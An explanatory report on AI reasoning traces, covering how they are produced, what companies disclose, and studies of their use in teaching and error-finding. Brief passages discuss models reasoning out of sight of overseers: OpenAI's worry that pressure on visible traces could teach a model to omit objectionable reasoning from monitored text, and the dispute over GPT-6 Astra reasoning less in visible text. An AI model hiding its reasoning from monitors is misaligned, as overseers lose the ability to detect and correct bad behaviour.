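# What Teachers, Developers and Researchers Can Learn from Reading AI Reasoning

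## What is visible AI reasoning, and who can read it?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text an AI model writes between a question and its final answer. These models are language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and compute each token from the text before it. The steps a model has already written can therefore help it with later steps. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before answering. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tells developers to expect a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on how hard the problem is.

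Visible AI reasoning began as a way of wording questions. In 2022, researchers at Google Brain and the University of Tokyo found that adding "Let's think step by step" raised scores on mathematics tests by up to 340%, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a Social Science Research Council post. Developers later trained models to reason this way, and OpenAI's o1 model of 2024 was perhaps the first serious attempt.

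A small invented case gives an idea of what such text looks like. A student asks a model what an £80 coat costs after a shop cuts the price by 25% and then takes a further 10% off the reduced price. The trace might run:

> The coat starts at £80. A quarter of 80 is 20, so after the first discount it costs £60. Now the extra 10%. 10% of 80 is 8, so take off another £8. That gives 52. Wait, let me check the subtraction. 80 − 20 = 60, and 60 − 8 = 52. Yes, that works.

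The model then answers £52. The correct price is £54, because the further 10% applies to £60 and comes to £6. The 10% step is the only error in the arithmetic. The passage that begins with "Wait" is an example of reflection, a place where the trace appears to check, doubt or revise an earlier step. Here the check covers the subtraction, which was correct, but not the 10% step.

### How software tells the trace from the answer

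A trace is ordinary text. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) explains that developers train the model to write its working into a scratchpad, a part of the response that comes before the answer. The model also learns to write special markers around the working, and a program called a parser uses them to send the working and the answer to different places. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes this separation in gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. The working goes into a channel named "analysis" and the answer into one named "final". LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser* documents the same division for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which put their working between a pair of tags.

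The boundary is a learned convention, so it can fail. Ronacher describes older models that wrote their thoughts into a command-line tool when their reasoning was switched off. He also shows that a single line in gpt-oss's instructions sets its reasoning effort, and that the model learned in training how to respond to that line.

Software often discards the trace once the model has answered. DeepSeek's interface ignores traces from earlier turns in conversations without tools, and OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 leave them out by default. If a student asks such a model why it took 10% of 80, the model writes a new explanation, and it can see its earlier answer but not its earlier reasoning.

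### Training stages and checkpoints

Developers train a reasoning model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it does not consistently respond to a question with an answer.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model then imitates example responses, which for a reasoning model can include complete traces. The number of examples can be small. *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) cites s1-32B, whose developers fine-tuned an existing model on 1,000 questions with curated traces and added a method for controlling how long it reasons. It beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics.

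Reinforcement learning usually comes last, though developers sometimes repeat or skip stages. The model attempts problems, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. The reward here is usually for a correct final answer. When it depends on the answer alone, a trace that contains a mistake gets the same reward as one without mistakes if both reach the correct answer.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. A researcher with checkpoints from the end of pretraining, the end of supervised fine-tuning and several points during reinforcement learning can ask each one the coat question and compare what they write.

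### Who reads traces, and what they want to know

Teachers and students read a trace to learn from it, so they ask whether its steps explain the answer. But a wrong trace can be as clear and orderly as a right one. The steps in the coat example do explain how to get £52, which would mislead a student who doesn't notice the slip.

A developer, who builds a product on top of a model, needs to know where the reasoning went wrong. The answer already shows that a price is incorrect, but the reasoning can show that the model took the further discount from the original price. The developer could then change the instructions or the training examples, and would know the change was worth making if the same mistake appeared in forty other traces.

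Researchers want to know what training changed. They care less about the single wrong price than about whether the model wrote "Wait, let me check" before reinforcement learning or only after it, and whether the checking ever caught an error. To find out, they need many traces from more than one checkpoint, in the original wording.

### Raw traces, summaries and hidden reasoning

A raw trace is the text as the model wrote it. A reasoning summary is a shortened account of the trace that a company shows users instead. For the coat, a summary might read, "Applied the 25% discount, then the further 10%, and reached £52." This describes the trace fairly and contains no identifiable mistake, but the student loses the worked steps, the developer the location of the slip, and the researcher the original wording.

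People use "hidden reasoning" for two different situations. A company may withhold a full trace that its model wrote, in which case the text exists and somebody can read it. A model may also do part of its work without writing it down, which leaves no text to read. Hidden reasoning became a subject of public dispute in September 2026, when safety researchers said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reasons less in visible text than one would expect of such a model. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) noted that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, the technique that reduced the visible reasoning also improved the model's performance. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI's researchers later compared the company's models from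 GPT-5 to Astra and found that newer systems increasingly solve hard tasks without detailed written steps. The researchers attributed this partly to greater ability and partly to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation.

### What the companies show at the end of 2026

The four companies' developer documentation gives the clearest account of current practice: OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and DeepSeek's *思考模式* ("Thinking Mode"). Google's dates from September 2026 and covers its Gemini 2.5 and 3 models. The other three date from November. All four describe the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access a model.

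| Company | What the API returns by default | What a developer can request | Raw trace available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The answer | A reasoning summary, in some cases after the organisation verifies its identity | No |
| Anthropic | On newer models, the answer and an empty reasoning field | A reasoning summary by a different model | No |
| Google | The answer | A reasoning summary, which may be empty for simple requests | No |
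| DeepSeek | The trace and the answer, in separate fields | An answer without reasoning | Yes |

The three American companies have much the same policy. Each sends developers an encrypted or otherwise unreadable record of the reasoning, which their software can send back so that the model can continue its reasoning. Each also charges for the full trace. Anthropic warns developers that the number of tokens billed will not match the number they can see. OpenAI and Google report how many reasoning tokens a model used, so outsiders can know how long a trace is without being able to read it.

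Anthropic guards the text most closely. Several of its recent models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer, and the API labels such refusals "reasoning extraction". The company gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for summarising the reasoning. OpenAI deletes stored reasoning when a developer switches to a different model family or a less capable model, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the output of a better one.

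Anyone can read DeepSeek's traces. In a sample from the English edition of DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, and the trace shows that the model must first get tomorrow's date and then call the weather function. A developer whose application reported the wrong day's weather could check these steps in the trace for the mistake.

These rules have changed quickly. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes March 2025, when OpenAI's API returned no reasoning text but its chat website showed a short version. OpenAI had begun showing that version after DeepSeek released R1, which displayed a detailed and apparently raw trace. Anthropic's API then offered the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an option, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) presented it to the public as a model showing its working. No current setting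 returns that text. The survey is now useful mainly as history, but the difference it found between OpenAI's website and its API is still a reason not to assume that a chat app follows the API's rules.

### The arguments over disclosure

Error diagnosis is the most practical reason to show traces. Google releases only summaries, but in an August 2026 edition of *Gemini thinking* it advises developers to study them when a response is not what they expected. Chen and colleagues argue that traces could also support accountability. In their hypothetical examples, engineers use a self-driving car's reasoning to find what led to a collision, and a company discovers that its hiring tool favours certain groups. Both examples assume that the trace contains the considerations that actually determined the decision, and it may not.

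Openness also helps research, especially on small models. Chen and colleagues point to a model with 7 billion parameters (another word for weights) that rivalled OpenAI's o1-mini on some tests after learning from the traces of DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion. A laboratory without the money to train a very large model can still make a lot of progress using someone else's traces.

Competitors can also read visible reasoning, and this is the strongest argument for keeping it secret. If 1,000 well-chosen traces can improve a model as much as they improved s1-32B, even a small leak is valuable. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to build R1. Chen and colleagues add that attackers could study traces for weaknesses or use them to make fraud and misinformation more convincing, but they do not measure these risks.

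Their worry about misreading is harder to dismiss. Many users cannot judge a technical argument, and a detailed trace may give a doctor false confidence in a wrong diagnosis. Raw traces can also be long, repetitive and superficial, and some switch languages halfway through. But a summary is not necessarily safer. A summary of the coat problem reads more smoothly than the trace but leaves out the one line that would have revealed the mistake. The Social Science Research Council post noted in June 2025 that outsiders had no tools for checking whether a summary matched its trace.

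OpenAI also had a safety reason to keep traces private when it launched o1. If the public could read every trace, the company would come under pressure to train the model to write acceptable ones. The model might then learn to leave objectionable reasoning out of the text, and people monitoring the text for signs of bad behaviour would no longer find them. This argument is much weaker against showing traces to an auditor or a university than against publishing them to everyone.

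Cost is the weakest objection to releasing full reasoning traces. Chen and colleagues mention the expense of storing and validating them, but the companies already generate the text and charge customers for it, and summarising it requires another model.

### The proposal for tiered access

Because the risks depend on who is reading, Chen and colleagues propose different versions of the traces for different readers. Academic users would receive full raw traces with measures of the model's confidence. They would have to accept ethics reviews for sensitive subjects, remove personal information and agree not to redistribute or sell the material. Businesses would buy restricted access under licences that forbid using traces to reverse-engineer a model. The terms would depend on the risk of the application, the number of queries and the size of the company. Outside auditors and digital watermarks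 would help to catch violations, which would carry fines of up to 200% of the licence fee.

General users would get a concise step-by-step account, without jargon or detours, and a bold warning that the model may be wrong. They could switch to a more detailed version and report passages they found ambiguous. Regulators such as the EU's AI Office would oversee the arrangement.

The scheme would put most students in the general tier, where the developer prunes "redundant reasoning loops". This could remove false starts and their corrections, which may be what a learner needs to see. Businesses would get less than *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes, since its graduated scheme would give full traces to companies that use AI in critical applications. The academic tier would also be difficult to police, because it takes so few traces to train a rival model.

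Some outside readers already have selective access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has worked with OpenAI's full traces. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to process the traces only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A company's conditions on access can therefore limit what readers learn from the traces.

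None of these arrangements lets a researcher see what training changed, because a finished model's traces show only how it reasons after training. To see the change, a researcher has to compare traces from checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. Outside researchers can do this only if the developer publishes the weights of several checkpoints.

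## Does a model's visible reasoning help people learn or teach?

No published trial seems to have given learners raw reasoning traces and then tested what they learned. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on AI tutors, AI feedback and AI-written solutions, and even there few researchers measure learning. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 studies of tutors that run on large language models. Seventy-seven assessed teaching quality, but only 34 measured an outcome for the learner or the task.

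This evidence applies to some uses of traces more than others. A student can read a trace as a worked example, a teacher can check the reasoning behind a tutor's message or a grade, and a class can look for the mistake in a flawed trace.

### Reading a trace as a worked example

A worked example gives students a problem and its full solution to study. For the £80 coat, it would show both discounts taken correctly, down to £54. Research on worked examples is part of cognitive load theory, which starts from how little information people can hold in mind at once. Beginners who solve a problem unaided usually compare where they are with the goal and look for an operation that would close the gap. This search takes up much of their working memory, so they may reach the answer without noticing the pattern that would help with the next problem. Likourezos and Kalyuga cite studies from 1985 onwards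 in which novices learned more from worked examples than from solving problems with little guidance.

The advantage fades as students improve. With enough expertise they learn more from solving problems than from studying solutions, which researchers call the expertise-reversal effect. An example that saves a beginner from searching for a solution only repeats what an advanced student already knows. How students read also matters. *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026) cites research in which students who explained a solution to themselves in terms of its principles were better able to apply what they learned to new problems.

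On this theory, a raw trace is a poor worked example for a beginner. A textbook author picks one route and leaves out the rest. A trace may contain several routes, a check of each and a return to a route the model had dropped, and the beginner has to keep track of them all while working out which one solves the problem. An advanced student could cope with the detours, but would probably do better to solve the problem first and then use the trace to compare methods.

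The steps may also be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) recounts that developers have selected reasoning traces by their final answers since STaR, a 2022 method that kept the traces with correct answers and fine-tuned the model on them. Reinforcement learning now does something similar on a much larger scale. The paper studies grade-school mathematics, where a correct answer can come with an invalid trace. A student who checks the answer and then trusts the steps could learn a method that worked only by luck.

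### What an explanation adds after a mistake

A student could instead read the trace after attempting the problem, as a form of feedback. The closest experiment is in Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, which dates from November 2026. They recruited 400 American adults online, all of whom had just failed to write an equation for a rectangular fence with one side missing. Each participant then practised on three related problems: a fence with a gate, a fence with internal dividers and a fence whose materials had different prices. After every attempt the participant received one of four kinds of feedback, which the researchers had assigned at random:

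- the correct equation and nothing more;
- the equation with a prewritten explanation and a diagram;
- the same explanation plus two or three sentences by an AI model about the participant's own error;
- a chat with an AI tutor that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions, a style known as Socratic tutoring.

The test that followed included harder versions of the three practice problems. On these, participants who got some form of explanation did not reliably beat those who saw only the correct equation (p = .094; researchers usually require a value below .05). The explanation groups included the Socratic group, which did better than the two groups that only read explanations, so reading alone probably had an even smaller advantage. The personalised explanations did no better than the generic ones.

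Participants who received explanations nonetheless rated their feedback as more effective than the correct-answer group did, by 0.45 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). They also felt better prepared for the test. Asking students whether they found traces helpful may therefore be a poor way to judge the use of traces in classrooms.

The Socratic group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher on the harder practice problems than the two groups who read explanations. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = .048), and the researchers had predicted no benefit. The advantage did not extend to the two questions that went beyond the practised skills. The Socratic sessions averaged 13.3 minutes, against about 7 for the other groups, but participants found them less frustrating.

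In one exchange with the tutor, a participant had to fence a dog yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate, and wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, and the participant gave 2x + 2y. When the tutor asked about the gate, the participant removed a whole side. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the whole side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant arrived at 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. A trace for the same problem would have contained this equation and perhaps explained it well, but the participant would have had no reason to work out the role of the gate.

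The result fits poorly with research on worked examples, which suggests that novices like these should have gained most from guidance. But those studies compared worked examples with solving problems with little help, whereas everyone here saw the correct equation and could compare it with their own. Asher and colleagues also acknowledge that a meta-analysis found explanations usually better than correct answers alone, and suggest that their beginners may not have known enough to use the explanations. A study of whether reading traces helps students should therefore compare it with giving them the correct answer.

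When a student reads a trace also matters. Asher and colleagues describe an experiment in which an unrestricted chatbot reduced high school students' learning in mathematics. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided this harm, but its users learned no more than students with a textbook and notes. A trace usually contains the answer, so a student who reads it before trying the problem is in much the same position as one with the unrestricted chatbot.

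### An hour with an AI tutor

Conversation with an AI tutor produces gains in some settings. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Each person took a 27-question test in either mathematics or verbal reasoning, then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated educational videos. They then took a second test of the same length with different questions. The study used 13 AI tutors in each subject and gave them little instruction on how to teach.

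Students with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or about one and a half to two extra correct answers. They did about as well as students with human tutors, who were ahead by 0.58 points. The plausible range for the AI-tutored students, from 2.18 points behind to 1.03 ahead, fell within the 4.09-point margin that the researchers had decided to treat as equivalent. But that margin is two-thirds of the AI tutors' advantage over the videos, so "equivalent" is a loose description. In verbal reasoning alone, the researchers could not establish equivalence.

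The comparison with videos cannot show whether students learned from the dialogue, the practice questions or an hour of attention to the subject. It is even weaker evidence about traces, because the AI tutors taught through typed chat and practice problems. In the mathematics sessions, students whose tutors replied faster sent more messages, students who sent more messages completed more practice problems correctly, and those who completed more problems correctly improved more. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a long trace may hold students back by making them wait, even if they never read it.

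Students would also have to want to read a model's reasoning. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools. Students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors, and the gains in standardised test scores were small, at 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Students would probably open several thousand words of a model's reasoning even less often.

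### Teachers who check a tutor's messages

The best evidence on how teachers supervise an AI tutor comes from a trial in five British secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and the tutoring company Eedi, 2025) reports the results for 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, Eedi's mathematics platform offered either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor, depending on the pupil's group. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could send, change or replace it.

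The 17 tutors accepted 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% including those in which they edited only one or two characters, typically to remove an emoji. A later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

| Outcome for pupils who first answered wrongly | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the same question correctly on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
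| Answered any of the follow-up questions correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring worked better than the hints. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over the human tutors on the next unit is less certain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 in LearnLM's. The trial was exploratory, and the company that makes the model helped run it. It also tested the model and its supervisors together, so it doesn't show how LearnLM would have done alone.

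The tutors reviewed finished messages, and their edits suggest that a reasoning trace would have helped them little. In 44.3% of the edits, they changed the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood or lost patience. Another 19.5% adjusted the tone, for instance to greet a pupil the tutor had helped before. A tutor needs to know the pupil to see these problems. A trace would be more useful for catching factual errors, but there were only five, perhaps because Eedi gave the model an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer.

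Three of the five tutors whom the researchers interviewed said that the drafts had also given them new ideas about teaching. One, who had previously tried to identify a pupil's misconception herself, now saw the value of asking why the pupil had chosen an answer. These are only a few people describing their own practice, but reading a good trace could have the same benefit.

*Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that teachers' ability to identify likely misconceptions predicts learning gains better than knowledge of the correct answer alone. Reading model traces may not help teachers learn how pupils go wrong, because models seem to be poor stand-ins for pupils. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), researchers gave a model part of a learner's spoken reasoning, asked it to continue, and compared the result with what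 the learner had said. The paper's subtitle describes the models as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident". Real beginners hesitate and lose track of what they were doing, and a teacher who prepared only from model-written reasoning would not be ready for that.

### Teachers who check grades and feedback

Checking the written reasons matters more when the model also judges the student's work. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) had 70 students in a first-year statistics course at LMU Munich take a mock exam of 38 exercises on a platform that returned feedback from GPT-4. The platform gave the model the correct solutions and the marking guidelines. One of the researchers, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 pieces of feedback, and a second researcher checked the errors.

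They found errors in 167 pieces of feedback, or 6.99%. About 11% of the feedback on incorrect answers was wrong, compared with about 2.6% of the feedback on correct answers, so the students who most needed an explanation were about four times as likely to get a faulty one.

Some of the errors were easy to spot. One question asked what a regression coefficient of 0.3021 meant for household income and holiday spending. Ten students correctly answered that each extra euro of income was associated with about 0.3021 euros more spending, but GPT-4's feedback gave the right figure as 30 cents. The model solution had used cents, and GPT-4 treated the difference in units as a mistake. A teacher who saw only the lost marks would have to grade the answer again to find out why, but the written reason makes GPT-4's error obvious.

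Other errors would be hard for a first-year student to notice. In one exercise, GPT-4 used the wrong table to explain the quartiles in 34 cases, almost half of the feedback on that exercise. In another, it treated a yes-or-no variable for having children as the number of children, which led to errors in 30 more pieces of feedback. Several pieces explained statistical concepts misleadingly in fluent, confident prose. The researchers worry most about these, because a student who does not suspect an error will learn the wrong concept. In the end-of-term survey, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as rather useful or very useful, which suggests that such errors did little to reduce their trust.

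Two exercises produced 64 of the 167 faulty pieces of feedback, and in each exercise the same error kept recurring. A teacher with limited time would very probably have found both errors by reading five pieces per exercise, and correcting the prompt could then have fixed the feedback for everyone. Dickey and colleagues mention a similar pattern in research on grading students' written explanations of code, where models agreed moderately with human graders and differed from them in systematic ways.

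Misleading explanations of a concept take teachers more work to check, because they have to judge the statistics as well as the logic. The Munich researchers also used a stricter standard than the British trial, counting anything that might confuse a beginner and not just factual errors, so the two error rates are not comparable. The Munich feedback came from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, but there is little reason to expect that their mistakes will stop sounding convincing.

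The study measured the quality of feedback but did not test what students learned from it. It also did not compare teachers who saw only a grade with teachers who saw a grade and the reasons for it. Comparing how many grades each group correctly changed would directly test how much a written rationale helps teachers.

### A class hunt for the mistake

A flawed trace could be useful in class because of its flaw. Dickey and colleagues cite experiments by Durkin and Rittle-Johnson and by Booth and others in which students who studied incorrect examples understood the concepts better. The researchers usually set the incorrect example beside a correct one, and the effect was strongest when students also had to explain the important differences. A teacher could do this with the coat problem, where one solution takes 10% of £80 and the other takes 10% of £60. A student who has to say why only the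 second is right must think about what "a further 10%" refers to, which they might not do if they saw only the correct solution.

Dickey and colleagues tried a version of this with 220 students in an algorithms course at Purdue University in spring 2025. Each of six homework assignments ended with a very hard exercise, chosen because ChatGPT could not reliably solve it. Half of the students had to solve the exercise themselves. The other half gave it to ChatGPT, graded the answer, and said whether any error was minor or broke the solution. The two groups swapped roles after the midterm.

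In one exercise, students had to build the longest rollercoaster they could from spare parts that climb and drop by different amounts. The solution sorts the parts by how low each one dips, then fills in a two-dimensional table of parts against heights. ChatGPT failed to sort the parts and often used a table with only one dimension. A student who can explain why ChatGPT's approach fails is close to the main idea of the solution.

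Grading the flawed answers made no measurable difference to exam scores. On the midterm, before the swap, students who had graded ChatGPT's work averaged 60.7 out of 101, and those who had solved the problems averaged 61.8. The plausible range for the difference ran from 4.8 points worse to 2.6 points better for the students who graded, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. On a final exam question that used the same method as one of the homework exercises, students who had graded ChatGPT's answer to that exercise averaged 5.43 out of 15, and those who had solved it averaged 5.79. A matching midterm question was so hard that the median score was zero in both groups, so it can't show whether grading helped or hurt.

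Students who graded scored higher on the homework in the second half of the course, 6.72 out of 10 against 4.15. But the markers used different criteria for the two tasks, and the advantage did not carry over to the exams.

This is a fair test of replacing a hard problem with an error-finding exercise, but a weaker test of the theory about erroneous examples. Students graded a single flawed solution and did not have to write a correct one. The exercise was also worth only 10 of the 100 points in each assignment. Dickey and colleagues suggest a more structured exercise in which students find the first invalid step, explain why it fails and propose a repair. A teacher might also want to choose the type of error, but a trace contains whatever mistake the model made. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* describes a method for producing wrong worked answers that each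 contain a chosen class of student error.

### A proposal to study models' Bayesian reasoning

Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations*, makes the most specific case for showing pupils models' reasoning. He wants pupils to learn Bayesian reasoning (revising an estimate when new evidence arrives) by reading it and comparing models that disagree. His test problem comes from a colouring book for primary school children. A girl has left a card in one of three books, and only book 3 is next to a cat. The card is next to the cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time otherwise. The cat says the card is not next to it.

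Children can solve this by counting. Out of 100 cases, the card is next to the cat in 90, and in 18 of these the cat lies and says it is not. In the other 10 cases the cat truthfully says it is not 9 times. So the cat makes this statement 27 times, and the card is next to it in 18 of them:

18 / (18 + 9) = 2/3

The best guess is therefore book 3, and the cat is probably lying.

In February 2025 Araya gave the problem to three models, first in its plain form and then with added instructions to count cases, to use 100 plastic blocks, and to colour the blocks for a 12-year-old.

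| Added instruction | Gemini Flash 2.0 | ChatGPT o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Book 3 by a faulty argument; the wrong book on a second run | The wrong book | Book 3, with a sound calculation |
| Count cases | Book 3 by a faulty argument | Book 3, with a sound calculation | Book 3, but with a probability of 50% |
| Use blocks | Book 3, but left out the 9 truthful cases | Book 3, counting cases instead of blocks | Book 3, with a sound calculation |
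| Colour the blocks | Book 3, but left out the 9 truthful cases | Book 3, after correcting a confusion about the colours | Book 3, with the right count and the wrong colours |

Eleven of the thirteen runs chose the right book, but five of those eleven gave a wrong argument or probability. Gemini's first run, for instance, relied mainly on the 90% and gave too little weight to what the cat said. A pupil who checked only the answer would have taken this run for a good example. Araya sees the errors as opportunities for discussion, though he concedes that primary school pupils would struggle to tell whether the arguments are wrong.

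The reasoning was also poorly suited to children. Araya cites a study in which fourth- to sixth-graders could not solve such problems when they were given percentages. When they were given counts, their results improved with each grade, and sixth-graders did as well as adults who worked with percentages. Yet none of the three models counted cases until Araya asked. When he asked for an explanation for a 12-year-old, DeepSeek's response was 8,457 words long, though counting solves the problem in a few lines.

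Araya did not try the material on pupils, and he ran most prompts only once, on models that are now well out of date. For o3-mini, he may also have seen only ChatGPT's shortened version of the reasoning. His examples are still good material for a lesson. A teacher could show pupils Gemini's count of 18 blocks beside the full count of 27 and ask which cases are missing. Researchers who study erroneous examples recommend this kind of contrast. The exercise would also not depend on pupils' ability to find the fault unaided, which researchers have tested separately with law-school admission questions, planted errors and moral judgements.

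## Can readers find the errors in a model's reasoning?

Readers notice many of the errors that researchers plant in short traces, but they are worse at identifying the faulty step. They also report errors in sound reasoning, and their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

Detecting an error, locating it and avoiding false alarms are separate skills. A reader who suspects that the coat trace's answer of £52 is wrong has detected an error. To locate it, the reader must point to the line that takes 10% of £80. A reader who objects to a sound trace that reaches £54 has raised a false alarm. A reader can be good at one of these skills and bad at another, so a single percentage for "errors found" can mislead.

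### Detection and false alarms

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 American online workers to judge one piece of moral reasoning each. Each worker saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, a chain of reasoning about it, and a verdict that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

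GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the reasoning, and two annotators checked that it was sound. The researchers left some chains of reasoning unchanged and put one error in each of the others. For an omission, they deleted a step that the verdict depended on and edited the text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with the rest of the chain. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

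| Chain | Readers who reported an error | Difference from clean chains |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 23.9 points |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 53.5 points |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 50.8 points |

A reader who called every chain faulty would catch every error without being able to tell good reasoning from bad. A simple measure of that ability is the detection rate minus the 15.5% false alarm rate. For omissions the difference is only 24 points, because about 15 in every 100 readers would probably have reported an error even if nothing had been missing.

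False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a teacher gives a class 100 traces, 20 of which contain a contradiction. At these rates, pupils would report about 14 of the 20 flawed traces and about 12 of the 80 sound ones, so just over half of their reports would be right. If only 5 of the traces contained a contradiction, pupils reading just as carefully would report 3 or 4 of them and about 15 sound ones, so fewer than one report in five would be right. A company that asks staff to review the traces of a fairly accurate model would face the same problem.

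Omissions are probably hard to notice because a text with a missing step can still read smoothly, whereas a contradiction puts two incompatible sentences on the page. If the coat trace went straight from £60 to "so the final price is £52", a reader would have to work out the missing discount to see the mistake. Park and colleagues also suggest that some readers thought the omitted steps were too obvious to mention, in which case they may have judged the chain fairly. Even so, the errors readers are most likely to miss may also be the ones they meet most often, since an automated judge found omissions to be the most common error in reasoning that six models wrote without any tampering.

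Readers who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as readers who saw reasoning without errors, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale. Readers who reported the error gave an average rating of 1.99. Readers missed the error and rated either their agreement or their trust at 5 or higher in 27.5% of omission cases, 14.5% of contradiction cases and 13.0% of hallucination cases.

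### Agreement with the answer

People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error in the reasoning (correlation −0.29, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). This doesn't show that agreement makes people careless, and Park and colleagues don't claim it does. Participants looked for errors before rating their agreement, so some may have disagreed because they had found a mistake.

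The experiment's design allows a better test. Every scenario had two versions, one with the verdict of the benchmark's human annotators and one with the opposite verdict. Participants did not choose which version they saw.

| Chain | Reported an error when the verdict matched the annotators' | Reported an error when the verdict was the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
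| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

Readers reported more errors of every kind when most people would reject the verdict. But they also reported more errors in clean chains, and the gap in reported errors between flawed and clean chains changed little. For contradictions, the gap was 51 points with the annotators' verdict and 55 with the opposite one. For omissions, it fell from 27 to 21. An unwelcome verdict seems to make readers more suspicious without making them much better at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

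These figures also cast some doubt on the 15.5% false-alarm rate, which is roughly the average of 4% and 27%. A chain that leads to the wrong verdict arguably contains an error, even if the researchers planted none, so some of the readers in the 27% may have been right to object. The 4% is probably closer to how often these readers invent errors in reasoning whose conclusion they accept.

Traces with plausible answers therefore need the most careful checking, since readers are least inclined to look for mistakes in them. With the annotators' verdict, readers reported only 31% of the omissions. A pupil who has already arrived at £52 would read the coat trace in much the same frame of mind and probably find it convincing.

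### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also randomly varied the tone of the chains. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and confident versions used phrases such as "clearly" and "without doubt". Readers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone had no measurable effect on how much readers agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

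The effect is modest, and part of it may be harmless. The three percentages average about 46%, close to the average for all the chains in the experiment, whereas the flawed chains alone average about 58%. The percentages therefore seem to include clean chains, so confident wording may have led readers to raise fewer false alarms as well as to miss some errors. But the effect was strongest for omissions, so readers probably did miss real mistakes because of the confident wording.

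Readers of confident chains found less to object to but did not report more trust, so reviewers can't rely on feeling more trustful as a warning sign. One precaution would be to remove words such as "obviously" from traces before people check them, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Naming the faulty step

Someone deciding whether to use an answer only needs to know whether it contains an error. A pupil learning from the mistake, or a developer fixing it, also needs to know which step is wrong. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested whether readers can find errors in a model's reasoning, with 50 people recruited in university classes.

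The researchers had GPT-5 solve arithmetic word problems, questions that combine several facts, and logic puzzles. It solved each problem in six formats:

- a direct answer, with no request for reasoning;
- plain step-by-step reasoning, which the instruction "Let's think step by step" produced;
- several separate attempts, with a vote on the answer;
- a plan followed by its execution;
- a series of smaller subproblems, each building on the last;
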